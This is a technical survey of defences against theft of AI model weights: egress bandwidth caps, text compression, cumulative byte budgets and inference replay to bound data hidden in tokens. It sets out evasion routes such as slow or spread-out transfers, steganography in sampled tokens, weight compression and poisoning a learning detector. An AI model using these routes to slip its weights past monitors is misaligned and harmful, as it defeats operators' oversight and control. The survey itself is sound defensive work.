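Machine-learning detectors learn from examples what normal traffic looks like instead of calculating it from the job's configuration. NVIDIA's UFM Cyber-AI is a commercial product of this kind, and similar systems already find faults in training clusters. *Minder* (2024) looks for machines whose measurements differ from the rest. In more than a year of production use, it reacted to faults in 3.6 seconds on average, and about 90% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.904). *Flare* (2025) mentions Greyhound, which uses a change-point algorithm to find training steps that take too long.

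Precision depends on how common the event is, so *Minder*'s precision wouldn't apply to theft even if its detection and false-alarm rates did. A training task in that study had about two faults a day, which at the reported accuracy implies roughly 68 false alarms a year for each task. With the same rates and one theft a year, only about 1% of alarms would be genuine.

Labelled examples of exfiltration exist for other networks. *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF* (2026) provides data on exfiltration through requests to DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. One of its two datasets has 1,048,575 encrypted flows, of which 32,137 are exfiltration. That is about 3%, far more than any cluster operator should expect. Muntaka, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks*, trained a detector on public recordings of anonymity-network traffic. Neither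 kind of traffic resembles a cluster's collectives and checkpoints.

No comparable public dataset appears to exist for training clusters. A useful one would cover months of counters and flow records from ordinary training, checkpoints, restarts and weight updates, along with the job configurations and the register. It would also need staged transfers of known size, speed and route in each of those phases, and labels for the harmless events that look most like theft, such as replacement servers and emergency copies. Operators have reason not to publish this data because the traffic would reveal how they train their models and where their monitoring is weak.

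CUSUM needs much less data than a learned detector. It requires only enough clean traffic to measure the noise, and a decision about the smallest excess worth detecting. It also gives investigators a reason for each alarm, such as 20 GB of unexplained data on a named link since midnight. A learned detector can still be useful for predicting the irregular part of legitimate traffic, or for deciding which alarms staff should look at first. But if it keeps learning from live traffic, a thief who starts slowly and speeds up over several weeks could train it to treat the theft as normal.

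## Capping the bandwidth that leaves the boundary

An alarm takes time to sound and staff need time to respond, but a thief with a 400 Gb/s link can send out 1 TB in 20 seconds. An outbound cap, an enforced limit on how fast data can leave the boundary, slows the theft and gives staff more time to respond. It works even if the intruder controls every server inside the boundary, as long as the intruder can't lift the cap.

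### How much time a cap buys

The shortest possible theft takes the size of the model divided by the rate of the cap.

| Outbound cap | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days |

Capping outbound bandwidth gives staff time to respond to a theft: they have most of a day at 100 Mb/s, whereas at 10 Gb/s the copy finishes before anyone has read the alarm. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post by the researcher Roy Rinberg, distinguishes thefts that finish before people can intervene, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts that take so long, such as two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one. Rinberg expects a cap to turn the first kind into the second, giving monitoring and response time to stop it.

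The operator can't set the cap below the traffic that has to leave. Suppose V is the data that legitimately leaves each day, h is the headroom (the cap as a multiple of V) and W is the size of the model:

**days a cap buys = W ÷ (h × V)**

An exit that carries only the measurements from Lablup's cluster sends 2.3 GB a day. A 1 Mb/s cap allows 10.8 GB a day, nearly five times as much, and stealing a 1 TB model would still take 93 days. But a public inference service that sends out 1 TB of text a day needs a cap of at least 93 Mb/s, so a thief who took over the whole link could send out the same model in a day.

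### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt argued for such caps in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Emails and source code are small enough to leave quickly over almost any link, but model weights are very large, and a model's answers are short.

Greenblatt's estimate of the total output starts from the usual rule for compute-efficient training, about 20 training tokens per parameter. A developer that expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on would have done better to spend more on training. Over its lifetime, the best model should therefore generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, which puts its total output within a few orders of magnitude of the size of its weights. The argument is weaker for cheaper models, which developers build to serve huge numbers of requests.

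Later estimates suggest that popular services are near the unfavourable end of that range. Rinberg's post puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, but its own assumptions give about 4 TB, because the calculation counts a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. A commenter on the post estimated that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB a day and that a frontier model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed. On those figures, the text leaving a data centre each day is roughly the size of one model's weights, and the total over six months is about 180 times that size.

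Even in 2024, Greenblatt gave only a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that limits and compression would be a useful defence without such a strong guarantee. Part of the case for limits is that an intruder who wanted to stay hidden could usually use only a fraction of the capped bandwidth, because customers would notice if their answers stopped or turned to nonsense.

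The same post suggests regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. It helps only if the intruder can't keep an unshuffled copy somewhere inside the boundary.

### RAND's limits

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives figures for outbound limits. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the one below. The limits start at SL3, and all the figures except the one for SL5 are examples. The table applies these figures to a 1 TB model.

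| Level | What the limit covers | Limit | Steady rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | One of three suggested ways for staff to work with weights | Under 1% of the weights a year | 2.5 kb/s | 100 years |
| SL4 | All continuous connections out of the protected area | 5% of the weights a year | 13 kb/s | 20 years |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including drives and paper | 50 GB a month | 152 kb/s | 20 months |

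An SL5 operator has to meet the SL4 limit as well as the SL5 one, which looks looser. The 50 GB limit covers every way out, people must review and approve each extraction, and RAND expects extractions to be rare. The weights may leave only inside a tamperproof device.

Some of the SL3 examples are inconsistent. RAND describes a server whose output is limited to 400 KB an hour and converts this to about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 890 bits (111 bytes) per second. Another example gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who took over all 50 could extract 600 GB in a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. An operator should therefore calculate the total for all accounts, not just the quota for one.

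RAND also recommends assuming an effective model size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory. A thief may need only 4 bits per weight, and in a mixture-of-experts model perhaps a quarter of the weights would already give dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink a trillion-parameter model stored in 2 TB to 125 GB. An operator who follows RAND's advice for a 1 TB model would apply the 5% to 100 GB and let out only 5 GB a year.

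Limits this low rule out a large public service. Even without the discount, a limit of 5% of 1 TB a year allows 137 MB a day, or about 70 million tokens at 2 bytes each. A service that sends out 1 TB a day sends about 7,300 times as much. RAND says setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic described these as more unusual and experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new controls. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to send out the weights before being detected. It also reported that the work had already improved detection, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could impose any limit.

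Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists the controls first among its notable security measures and describes them as making theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the capped rate. Publishing it would help a thief plan, but without it, outsiders can't tell whether the cap would delay a theft by minutes or months. According to both documents, these protections aren't meant to stop state attackers that target the company specifically or insiders with lasting access to the weights.

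The 2025 report mentions networks with no outside connection as a possible later step. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slowed its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security these environments would also need.

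### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into requirements. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list the head of information security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole draft.

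The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, can span several sites but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the protected models and every system with direct access to them, including the systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Researchers' offices and the machines that run experiments designed by AI models are in the outer layer.

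The cap applies where data leaves an enclave, so it limits transfers to the developer's own staff as well as to outsiders. The rules are as follows:

- Hardware enforces the limit on outbound data, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.
- Each enclave occupies a single facility.
- No network may connect two enclaves directly.
- Any transfer too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical media.

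Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a rate that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They say the approach works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the organisation needs other controls.

Most of the draft's practical advice is about reducing how much data has to leave the enclave. An operator can move a system that needs a lot of data into the enclave, so that its traffic never crosses the capped boundary. Otherwise, software in the enclave can reduce the output before it leaves, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its responses or sending totals instead of raw results. A strong model could also send out only the plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to write the code. The draft assumes that the developer uses its best models mainly for in-house AI research,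 so it doesn't have to deal with the output of a public service.

Physical media make the cap workable but create another way for data to leave. A courier who carries a 2 TB drive between sites once a day moves as much data as a link running at 185 Mb/s all day. RAND is stricter about such media. Apart from its tamperproof device for the weights, it wants anything that leaves an isolated network to be on media that can hold at most a hundredth of the full model.

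### Software, a switch or a slow wire

How much a cap is worth after a break-in depends on what the intruder has to control to remove it.

| Where the limit is | What an intruder needs to lift it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the servers | Administrator rights on the servers | RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel and any limit in it |
| A switch or router at the exit | Control of that device or its management system | A configuration mistake can remove the limit |
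| A link that can't go faster | Physical access to the equipment | The speed suits only one level of demand |

Software can give each user a separate quota, which the other two can't easily do. A software limit shouldn't be the only one, because the cap matters most when an intruder already has administrator rights.

A switch is outside the servers' control and can enforce almost any rate. But the flaws in switch and fabric-management software described earlier could let an intruder change the setting. A fast port configured to run at 100 Mb/s has the same weakness, since whoever controls the switch can set it back to full speed.

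A physically slow link is the simplest cap to check. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth for SL4, and Greenblatt proposes upload cables too slow to send the weights quickly. The slowest common form of Ethernet runs at 10 Mb/s, at which 1 TB takes just over nine days. Lower caps need other hardware, such as a serial line or a purpose-built limiter. RAND recommends that all connections out of an SL4 area pass through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code.

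Greenblatt would also measure the traffic independently of the device that limits it. Optical splitters can copy the light in the outgoing fibre to several traffic meters, ideally built from different manufacturers' parts and without network connections of their own. An intruder would then have to defeat all the meters to hide excess traffic.

Incoming data needs separate treatment because it can be far larger than outgoing data. A data diode physically allows data to travel in only one direction, so stolen data cannot leave through a link with an inbound diode. The model's answers still have to leave by another link, and that link needs the bandwidth cap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites built around such diodes to run trained models even when the most capable states attack. It concludes that operators could build such sites today with proven technology,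 but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their software is fixed and their connections are limited.

Without a diode, even downloads use some of the outbound allowance. Under TCP, the usual protocol for reliable transfers, the receiver sends back an acknowledgement for roughly every two packets. These acknowledgements can amount to about 2% of the incoming volume, so loading training data at 1 Gb/s could send 20 Mb/s outward, 20 times what a 1 Mb/s cap allows.

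### Leaving room for bursts

Real traffic is uneven. If a site averages 1 Mb/s but sometimes needs 100 Mb/s for a few minutes, a cap set for the peak lets 1 TB out in 22 hours instead of 93 days. Rinberg answers this objection with token-bucket limiting, a standard method that allows short bursts but caps the total over a longer period.

The limiter keeps an allowance, the "bucket", which fills at a fixed rate r up to a maximum b. Sending a byte uses up a byte of the allowance, and when the bucket is empty, data can leave only as fast as the bucket refills. Therefore:

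**most data that can leave in time t = b + r × t**

With a 5 GB bucket that refills at 1 Mb/s, the site can send at 100 Mb/s for almost seven minutes. A thief who starts with a full bucket gains 5 GB, which would take less than half a day to send at 1 Mb/s, so stealing 1 TB still takes 92 days.

A link alone can't count traffic this way, so the operator can put a token-bucket limiter in front of a 100 Mb/s link. If an intruder breaks the limiter, sending 1 TB over the link still takes 22 hours. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic from all exits. With a separate 100 Mb/s cap on each of ten exits, 1 TB could leave in 2.2 hours. With separate 1 Mb/s caps on 10,000 servers, it could leave in 13 minutes.

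### Compressing text so the cap can be lower

A service that compresses its answers before they cross the boundary can run under a lower cap. Model weights are much harder to compress, so a thief gains less from compression. Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between an inner site, which holds the strong model, and an outer site, which deals with users. Both sites hold the same weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate.

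1. The outer site sends the user's question to the inner site with an identifying number.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner site compresses the answer with the help of the weaker model and sends it out with the number.
4. The outer site uses its own copy of the weaker model to recover the exact text and passes it to the user.

The compression method is arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for tokens to which the weaker model assigns a higher probability. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so one with a 50% probability takes 1 bit and one with a 90% probability takes about 0.15 bits. An uncompressed token takes about 16 bits.

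In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter open model to compress real conversations between people and chatbots to an average of 18% of their original size. They then trained small add-ons to the model, called adapters, on subjects such as code or philosophy. When software chose the adapter from the user's question alone, the average fell to 10%.

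They also tried asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics, this reduced the figure from 7.3% for the original answers to 3.9%, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced it further to 3.4%.

The next table applies these results to a service with 1 TB of text a day and a 1 TB model, with no headroom. The ratios come from different kinds of text, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

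| How the text leaves | Share of original size | Lowest possible cap | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 93 Mb/s | 1 day |
| Compressed with the base model | 18% | 17 Mb/s | 5.6 days |
| Compressed with adapters | 10% | 9.3 Mb/s | 10 days |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 3.9% | 3.6 Mb/s | 26 days |

Ten days is a large improvement on one, but it falls short of what Greenblatt hoped for. The optimistic case in 2024 was 0.1 bits per token. In one example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would compress to a tenth of the model's size. A compression ratio of 10% is about 1.5 bits per token for the open model that Rinberg and colleagues used, and at that rate the books would take up 1.5 times as much data as the model. A small experiment in Greenblatt's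 post got below 1 bit per token, but its answers were easier to predict because they always used the model's most likely next token.

The most extreme method in the paper sends no text. A small model outside the boundary attempts the problem, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The strong model inside answers them, and the small model uses the answers to revise its solution. Only the ten bits of answers have to cross the boundary, because a copy of the small model inside can reproduce the questions. This is 0.06% to 0.37% of the length of a full answer, which would stretch a theft in the example above to between nine months and four and a half years.

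The results don't yet support using the method. Among problems that the small model first got wrong and a stronger one could solve, it corrected 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But the small model did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions. On grade-school mathematics it corrected 19% alone and 23% with the strong model's help, and on a set of competition problems it did better alone. The strong model also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. Rinberg considers the method unready for production.

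Ordinary compression has practical problems too. The two copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message undecodable. Packet headers are another problem, because ten tokens compress to about 15 bits while the standard headers of a single internet packet take at least 320. Greenblatt proposes putting pieces of many users' answers into each message, with very short identifiers.

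### Large outputs that aren't text

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) notes that images and audio are harder to fit under a cap, and suggests using weak models on both sides to compress them too. Rinberg and colleagues tested only text, so it's unclear how much bandwidth this would save.

Some data doesn't need to leave. Greenblatt notes that if a system generates several answers and picks the best, only that one has to cross the boundary. The operator should store the others inside for possible inspection. Reasoning that users never see can usually stay inside too. Researchers who need large amounts of output can work on machines beside the model, with a second cap on traffic from those machines to the outside. These measures could reduce traffic from AI agents considerably, since agents write far more intermediate text than final results.

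An operator can cap output tokens to limit what a thief can take through them, and can put a much lower cap on logs, administration and everything else. The web discussion *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* argues that nobody can cap output tokens because producing them is the purpose of the data centre, but this only rules out a cap below demand.

### Training across several sites

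A cap conflicts most directly with training one model at several sites. Suppose two sites training the 405-billion-parameter model each add up their own gradients and exchange the sums once per step. Each site would send 0.81 TB roughly every six seconds, which needs more than 1 Tb/s, about a million times the 1 Mb/s cap.

Under the SL5 draft, this traffic would have to travel on drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make multi-site training infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day by courier. In the example above, one daily delivery would replace about 14,000 exchanges, so the sites would need a training method that works even when they are out of sync for most of the day.

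Sending only the changed weights isn't enough either. The sparse updates described earlier are 32 to 54 times smaller than a full copy, but for a 1 TB model each is still 19 to 31 GB. Each would take 25 to 42 minutes to send at 100 Mb/s, and many jobs update more often than that.

An operator with less demanding security goals could treat both sites and the fibre between them as one area and cap only the bandwidth leaving that area. Anyone who defeated the encryption on the fibre could then copy the model without being limited by the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether any long-distance link can be secure against a capable state, even with encryption devices from two suppliers in series. They have asked for evidence that might change the rule.

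Serving a finished model from several sites is easier. Each site needs one copy per release, which can arrive on a drive and then spread to the local servers over the internal network.

### Small models

A bandwidth cap delays the theft of a file in proportion to the file's size. At 1 Mb/s, a 21-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter can leave in under four days. A 100 MB adapter takes 13 minutes, as long as a 1 TB model takes at 10 Gb/s. Passwords, source code and descriptions of training methods are smaller still, so a cap does almost nothing to protect them.

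Rinberg's post considers a company that runs a public model with a private adapter. Rinberg estimates from the usage of about 20 colleagues that such a team needs roughly 1 GB of output a day. A cap at that level would let a 100 MB adapter out in 2.4 hours. Compressing the text to 10% of its size would allow a cap one-tenth as high, and the adapter would then take about a day to leave.

RAND concedes that limiting the rate may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. An intruder might also try to train a small model inside the boundary to imitate the large one. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many GPUs for a long time.

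### Why the cap belongs at the exits

Inside the fabric, the training job needs to move more data than a thief does. In the 405-billion-parameter case, each GPU's port sends about 12.6 GB in a step of just over six seconds. A 100 Mb/s cap on the port would stretch that transfer to 17 minutes, and training would practically stop. A cap just above the port's average of 16 Gb/s would let the job continue, but more slowly because collectives come in bursts. A thief could still send 1 TB through the port in about eight minutes.

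The same reasoning helps decide where to draw the boundary. In the reinforcement-learning example with 64 replicas, the rollout servers receive 18,432 TB of weights every day, so they have to be inside the boundary with the trainers. Checkpoint storage belongs there too. Systems outside it should need only answers, measurements and other small results.

Every link that crosses the boundary needs to be under the cap, including storage gateways and the management network. One forgotten 1 Gb/s management port would let 1 TB out in 2.2 hours, however slow the main exit is.

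## Estimating what a slow transfer could move undetected

A thief inside the boundary can send data at a rate below the cap. The defender can't know which rate the thief will choose, but can calculate how long a complete copy would take at the worst-case rate.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., November 2025) distinguishes fast, intermediate and slow theft. A fast theft finishes before people can intervene, for example because 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks. A slow theft takes so long that newer models may have made the copy worthless by the time it is complete.

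The paper argues that under any detection scheme, a thief must either risk discovery or keep to a transfer rate the scheme misses. Rinberg's later post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, notes as an exception that a thief who can take the whole model in one operation has no reason to fear an alarm afterwards. The cap therefore has to rule out fast thefts, and the alarms have to ensure that any theft they miss is slow.

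### The time to lose a model

The calculation starts with the size of the model after compression, W. The thief can send no faster than the unused capacity under the cap, which is the cap C minus normal traffic U. To stay hidden, the thief must also keep below D, the largest sustained excess that the alarms miss. Therefore:

**time to loss = W ÷ the smaller of (C − U) and D**

The defence works if this time is longer than L, the useful life of the weights.

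Suppose an exit is capped at 10 Mb/s and normal traffic averages 6 Mb/s, leaving 4 Mb/s unused, and that the alarms catch any sustained excess of more than 0.5 Mb/s. The last column assumes fourfold compression.

| What limits the thief | Rate | Time for 1 TB | Time for 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap alone | 4 Mb/s | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| The cap and the alarms | 0.5 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |

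The fourfold figure is only an example. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed much further for theft than for everyday use, so the defender should choose a cautiously low W. RAND recommends at least a tenfold discount, which would reduce 185 days to less than 19.

In the 4 Mb/s row, the alarms will sound, and staff have 5.8 days to notice, investigate and cut the connection. In the 0.5 Mb/s row, no alarm prompts an investigation, so the only protection is the time the copy takes, and 46 days is probably too short for the weights to lose their usefulness. If the weights stay useful for a year, the alarms would have to catch a steady excess of 63 kb/s to protect the 250 GB copy, about one-eighth of the excess they catch now.

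D is a simplification, because a real detector such as CUSUM has no sharp limit and takes longer to detect a smaller excess. The calculation also assumes that normal traffic continues. A thief who displaced all of it could use the full 10 Mb/s and send 1 TB in just over nine days, but the systems that depend on the exit would stop working.

Brown and colleagues instead assume a fixed chance p of discovery each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. A 185-day theft succeeds 83% of the time at their assumed 0.1% a day, and 16% at 1% a day. To stop nine thefts in ten, the defender needs a daily chance of discovery of about 1.2% if the theft takes 185 days and about 4.9% if it takes 46.

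This model is useful because it includes everything that might expose an intruder, such as a traffic alarm, a routine server rebuild or a colleague's suspicion. Its weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that p doesn't depend on how active the thief is. A slower transfer should be harder to notice each day, so slowing it down adds less to the thief's risk of being caught than the formula implies.

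### How long weights stay useful

Karvonen proposed the same goal in 2024, that the theft should take longer than the time until the developer retires the model. Retirement is only a rough guide to L. A competitor may lose interest in a stolen model once better ones are on sale, but someone who wants it for a dangerous task may not, since the model can still do everything it could when it was new. The defender should therefore set L by the longest-lasting harm, which may last several years.

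The thief also needs access to the weights throughout the theft. If the developer deletes a model version from every system after 120 days, a thief who needs 185 days to copy it can't finish. Archived checkpoints weaken this protection because they may stay accessible long after the model is retired.

Ordinary security measures can make lasting access harder. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, staff accounts with special cloud privileges have to re-authenticate every hour. A thief who relied on one stolen session would lose access within an hour, while a 185-day transfer lasts 4,440 hours. Hourly re-authentication does little against an intruder who has installed software on a server.

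### Cumulative byte budgets

A cumulative byte budget limits the total data that can leave over a long period, however slow the transfer. In an early version, described in Karvonen's post, a small language model would check how predictable each outgoing message is. Ordinary text would pass without being counted, and everything else would count towards a daily allowance. A 2 TB model would take 2,000 days to leave at 1 GB a day and 20,000 days at 100 MB a day, so the scheme could tolerate many false positives. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that a capable attacker can hide data in text that looks ordinary, which would not count towards the budget.

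On an exit for logs and other predictable data, the defender can apply the budget to the residual. Suppose the operator investigates whenever unexplained outbound data reaches 20 GB in 30 days. A thief who stays within that budget needs just over a year to send 250 GB and about four years to send 1 TB, compared with 46 and 185 days in the worked example.

Detecting a slow transfer requires an accurate estimate of normal traffic. At 6 Mb/s, normal traffic totals 1.94 TB in 30 days, so a 20 GB theft would add only about 1%. Random errors are a minor problem at this scale. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1 Mb/s across independent five-minute samples, the monthly total has a standard deviation of only about 3.5 GB. The amount stolen grows in proportion to time, while random error grows with the square root of time, so the theft becomes easier to distinguish from random error over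 a longer period.

Constant errors don't average out. A prediction that is always 1% too low makes 19 GB of legitimate traffic look like theft every month, which nearly uses up the budget, and one that is always 1% too high hides the same amount of real theft. The operator therefore has to find the cause of any persistent residual, even a small one, because raising the expected level until the residual disappears could count a theft as normal traffic.

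The budget also shouldn't reset each month, because twelve monthly allowances of 20 GB add up to 240 GB, almost the whole compressed model. A running total for each model version, kept for as long as the weights are useful, shows how much of the model an attacker might already have. The operator might investigate at 20 GB in a month or at 25 GB over the version's lifetime, which is a tenth of the assumed compressed size. If an investigation finds an innocent cause, staff can subtract those bytes from the total and record why.

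### Transfers that are slow, spread out or badly timed for the defender

A thief can make a transfer harder to notice by slowing it down, spreading it over several exits or timing it for busy periods. Each change weakens a particular alarm, but another measurement can still help detect the transfer.

| How the transfer changes | Alarm it weakens | Measurement that still bears on it |
|---|---|---|
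| Slower | A limit on the rate | Cumulative byte budgets |
| Spread over exits | A limit on each link | Totals across all exits |
| Timed for busy periods | A limit that allows for heavy traffic | Read records at the checkpoint store |

The traffic that separate alarms miss adds up across exits, just as separate caps do. If ten exits each have an alarm that misses 0.5 Mb/s, together they can miss 5 Mb/s, enough to send 1 TB in 18.5 days. An alarm on the total can do better because independent random errors partly cancel, so the combined error for ten similar exits is only about 3.2 times that of one. Such an alarm might catch an excess above 1.6 Mb/s, which would stretch the theft to 59 days. With a single exit, the theft would take 185 days, so closing unneeded exits helps more than monitoring the total.

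Read records at the checkpoint store don't depend on how busy the exits are, and they show more than outgoing traffic does. If a thief compresses a 1 TB model to 250 GB after reading it, the store still records 1 TB of reads.

Records need to be kept for at least as long as the slowest theft worth catching would take. A 30-day log would cover less than a sixth of a 185-day transfer. If the thief had copied the model to another machine at the start, the log at the end of the transfer would no longer include the original read. Totals by client and folder take up little space, so an operator can keep them for years after the detailed records expire.

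Store records can't help if the weights come from accelerator memory or from an inference replica that received them legitimately. In those cases, the defender has to rely on the register of authorised copies and the graph of which machines exchange data.

### Checking the channel that has to stay open

A developer can close or severely restrict most outbound channels, but a public service has to send out the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking those answers by replaying the inference that produced them.

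A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one with the help of random numbers. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should produce almost the same text each time. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to depart from that text. The check works as follows:

1. The gateway between users and the inference servers logs each prompt and response, with the seed and the model version.
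2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of the logged responses and replays them on a trusted copy of the model. It can process a whole response in one pass, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently as writing it one token at a time.
3. For each token, the server estimates how likely an honest run would have been to produce it.
4. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

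Because rounding differences on GPUs make even honest runs diverge slightly, the verification server has to accept more than one token at some positions, and this leaves room for hidden data:

**hidden bits in an accepted token ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)**

A token can carry no hidden data if it is the only acceptable one at its position, and at most 1 bit if two are acceptable. In the paper's experiments, about 98% of positions had only one acceptable token. Without the check, each token could carry up to about 17 bits, since the largest model tested has a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens.

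The paper tested the check on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, a slowdown of more than 200 times. The paper therefore estimates that leaking a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days at 1 TB of output a day. The leakage figure is an upper bound for any method of hiding data in tokens that pass the check, so it doesn't depend on which method a thief uses.

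The paper's abstract gives a per-token false-positive rate of 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If errors were independent, 99% of 500-token responses would contain at least one false positive at the higher rate, compared with about 5% at the lower rate. In either case, the operator needs a way to combine the evidence before raising an alarm, such as the e-process that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues later tested.

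The bound also requires that the verification server is honest, the log is complete, and the thief cannot choose the seeds or predict which responses the server will replay. If those conditions hold, the sample can be small. When 1% of responses carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

### From a slowdown to a number of days

The 200-fold slowdown was measured on ordinary conversations. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown falls to between 60-fold and 118-fold under adverse conditions. At 1 TB of output a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take 60 to 118 days, or 15 to 30 days with fourfold compression. That puts the theft back in the intermediate range, where staff have to find it.

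A larger service also leaks more in total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring all traffic at a data centre's boundary to verify international agreements. It converts the bound to about 0.1 bits per token and applies it to 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. At that scale, the hidden channel carries about 40 Mb/s, enough to move a 1 TB model in under three days.

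The two estimates are compatible. The GPUs in this example would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, roughly 70 times as many as 1 TB of text contains at 2 bytes per token. Cankaya and colleagues call the example a worst case because it assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the attacker controls all the output. It still shows that an operator needs both the slowdown and the service's actual volume to calculate how long a theft would take.

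The leak also adds to whatever alarms miss at the other exits. For a service with 1 TB of text a day, 0.5% is about 0.46 Mb/s. If the operator also has the exit from the worked example, where alarms miss 0.5 Mb/s, the combined rate is 0.96 Mb/s, and 1 TB could leave in 96 days.

Making inference fully repeatable would shrink the channel, because the verification server would have to tolerate fewer rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. They also cite DeepSeek's release of software that keeps results the same when the batch size changes. However, the operator would have to log the hardware and software settings as well as the seed.

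These measurements apply to text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day. Adding one image a day multiplies the outgoing data by about 50, and adding half an hour of speech multiplies it by about 1,000. A text-only check would miss most of that data, so image and audio services need their own measured bound before the operator relies on a long estimated time to loss.

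### When part of a model is enough

Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. This is reasonable for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A copy of such a model with half its layers missing won't run properly, so stopping the theft at 90% is nearly as good as stopping it at 10%.

The assumption is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, where RAND suggests that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It fails for a private adapter on a public model, because the thief already has the public weights, so W is only the size of the adapter.

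An intruder can also complete a partial copy later. If staff cut off a transfer at 60% and the intruder regains access, only 40% remains. Replacing the model version might prevent this, but only if the old version is gone from every place the intruder could reach. Another option, which Greenblatt suggested, is to shuffle the weights regularly. Brown and colleagues tested a similar defence and found that an attacker could recover a usable layer at low cost, though recovering the whole model was much harder. The lifetime total for a version should therefore include weights lost in earlier incidents, and the defender shouldn't count on old pieces becoming useless.

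### What slow channels can still carry

Alarms and byte budgets protect small files no better than a cap does. The table uses transfer rates of 0.5 Mb/s, which the alarms miss in the worked example, and about 62 kb/s, the average rate allowed by the stricter budget of 20 GB in 30 days.

| What leaves | At 0.5 Mb/s | At 62 kb/s |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | under a millisecond | about 4 milliseconds |
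| 1 MB of source code | 16 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| A 100 MB adapter | 27 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| A 21-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes each | 7.8 days | 63 days |
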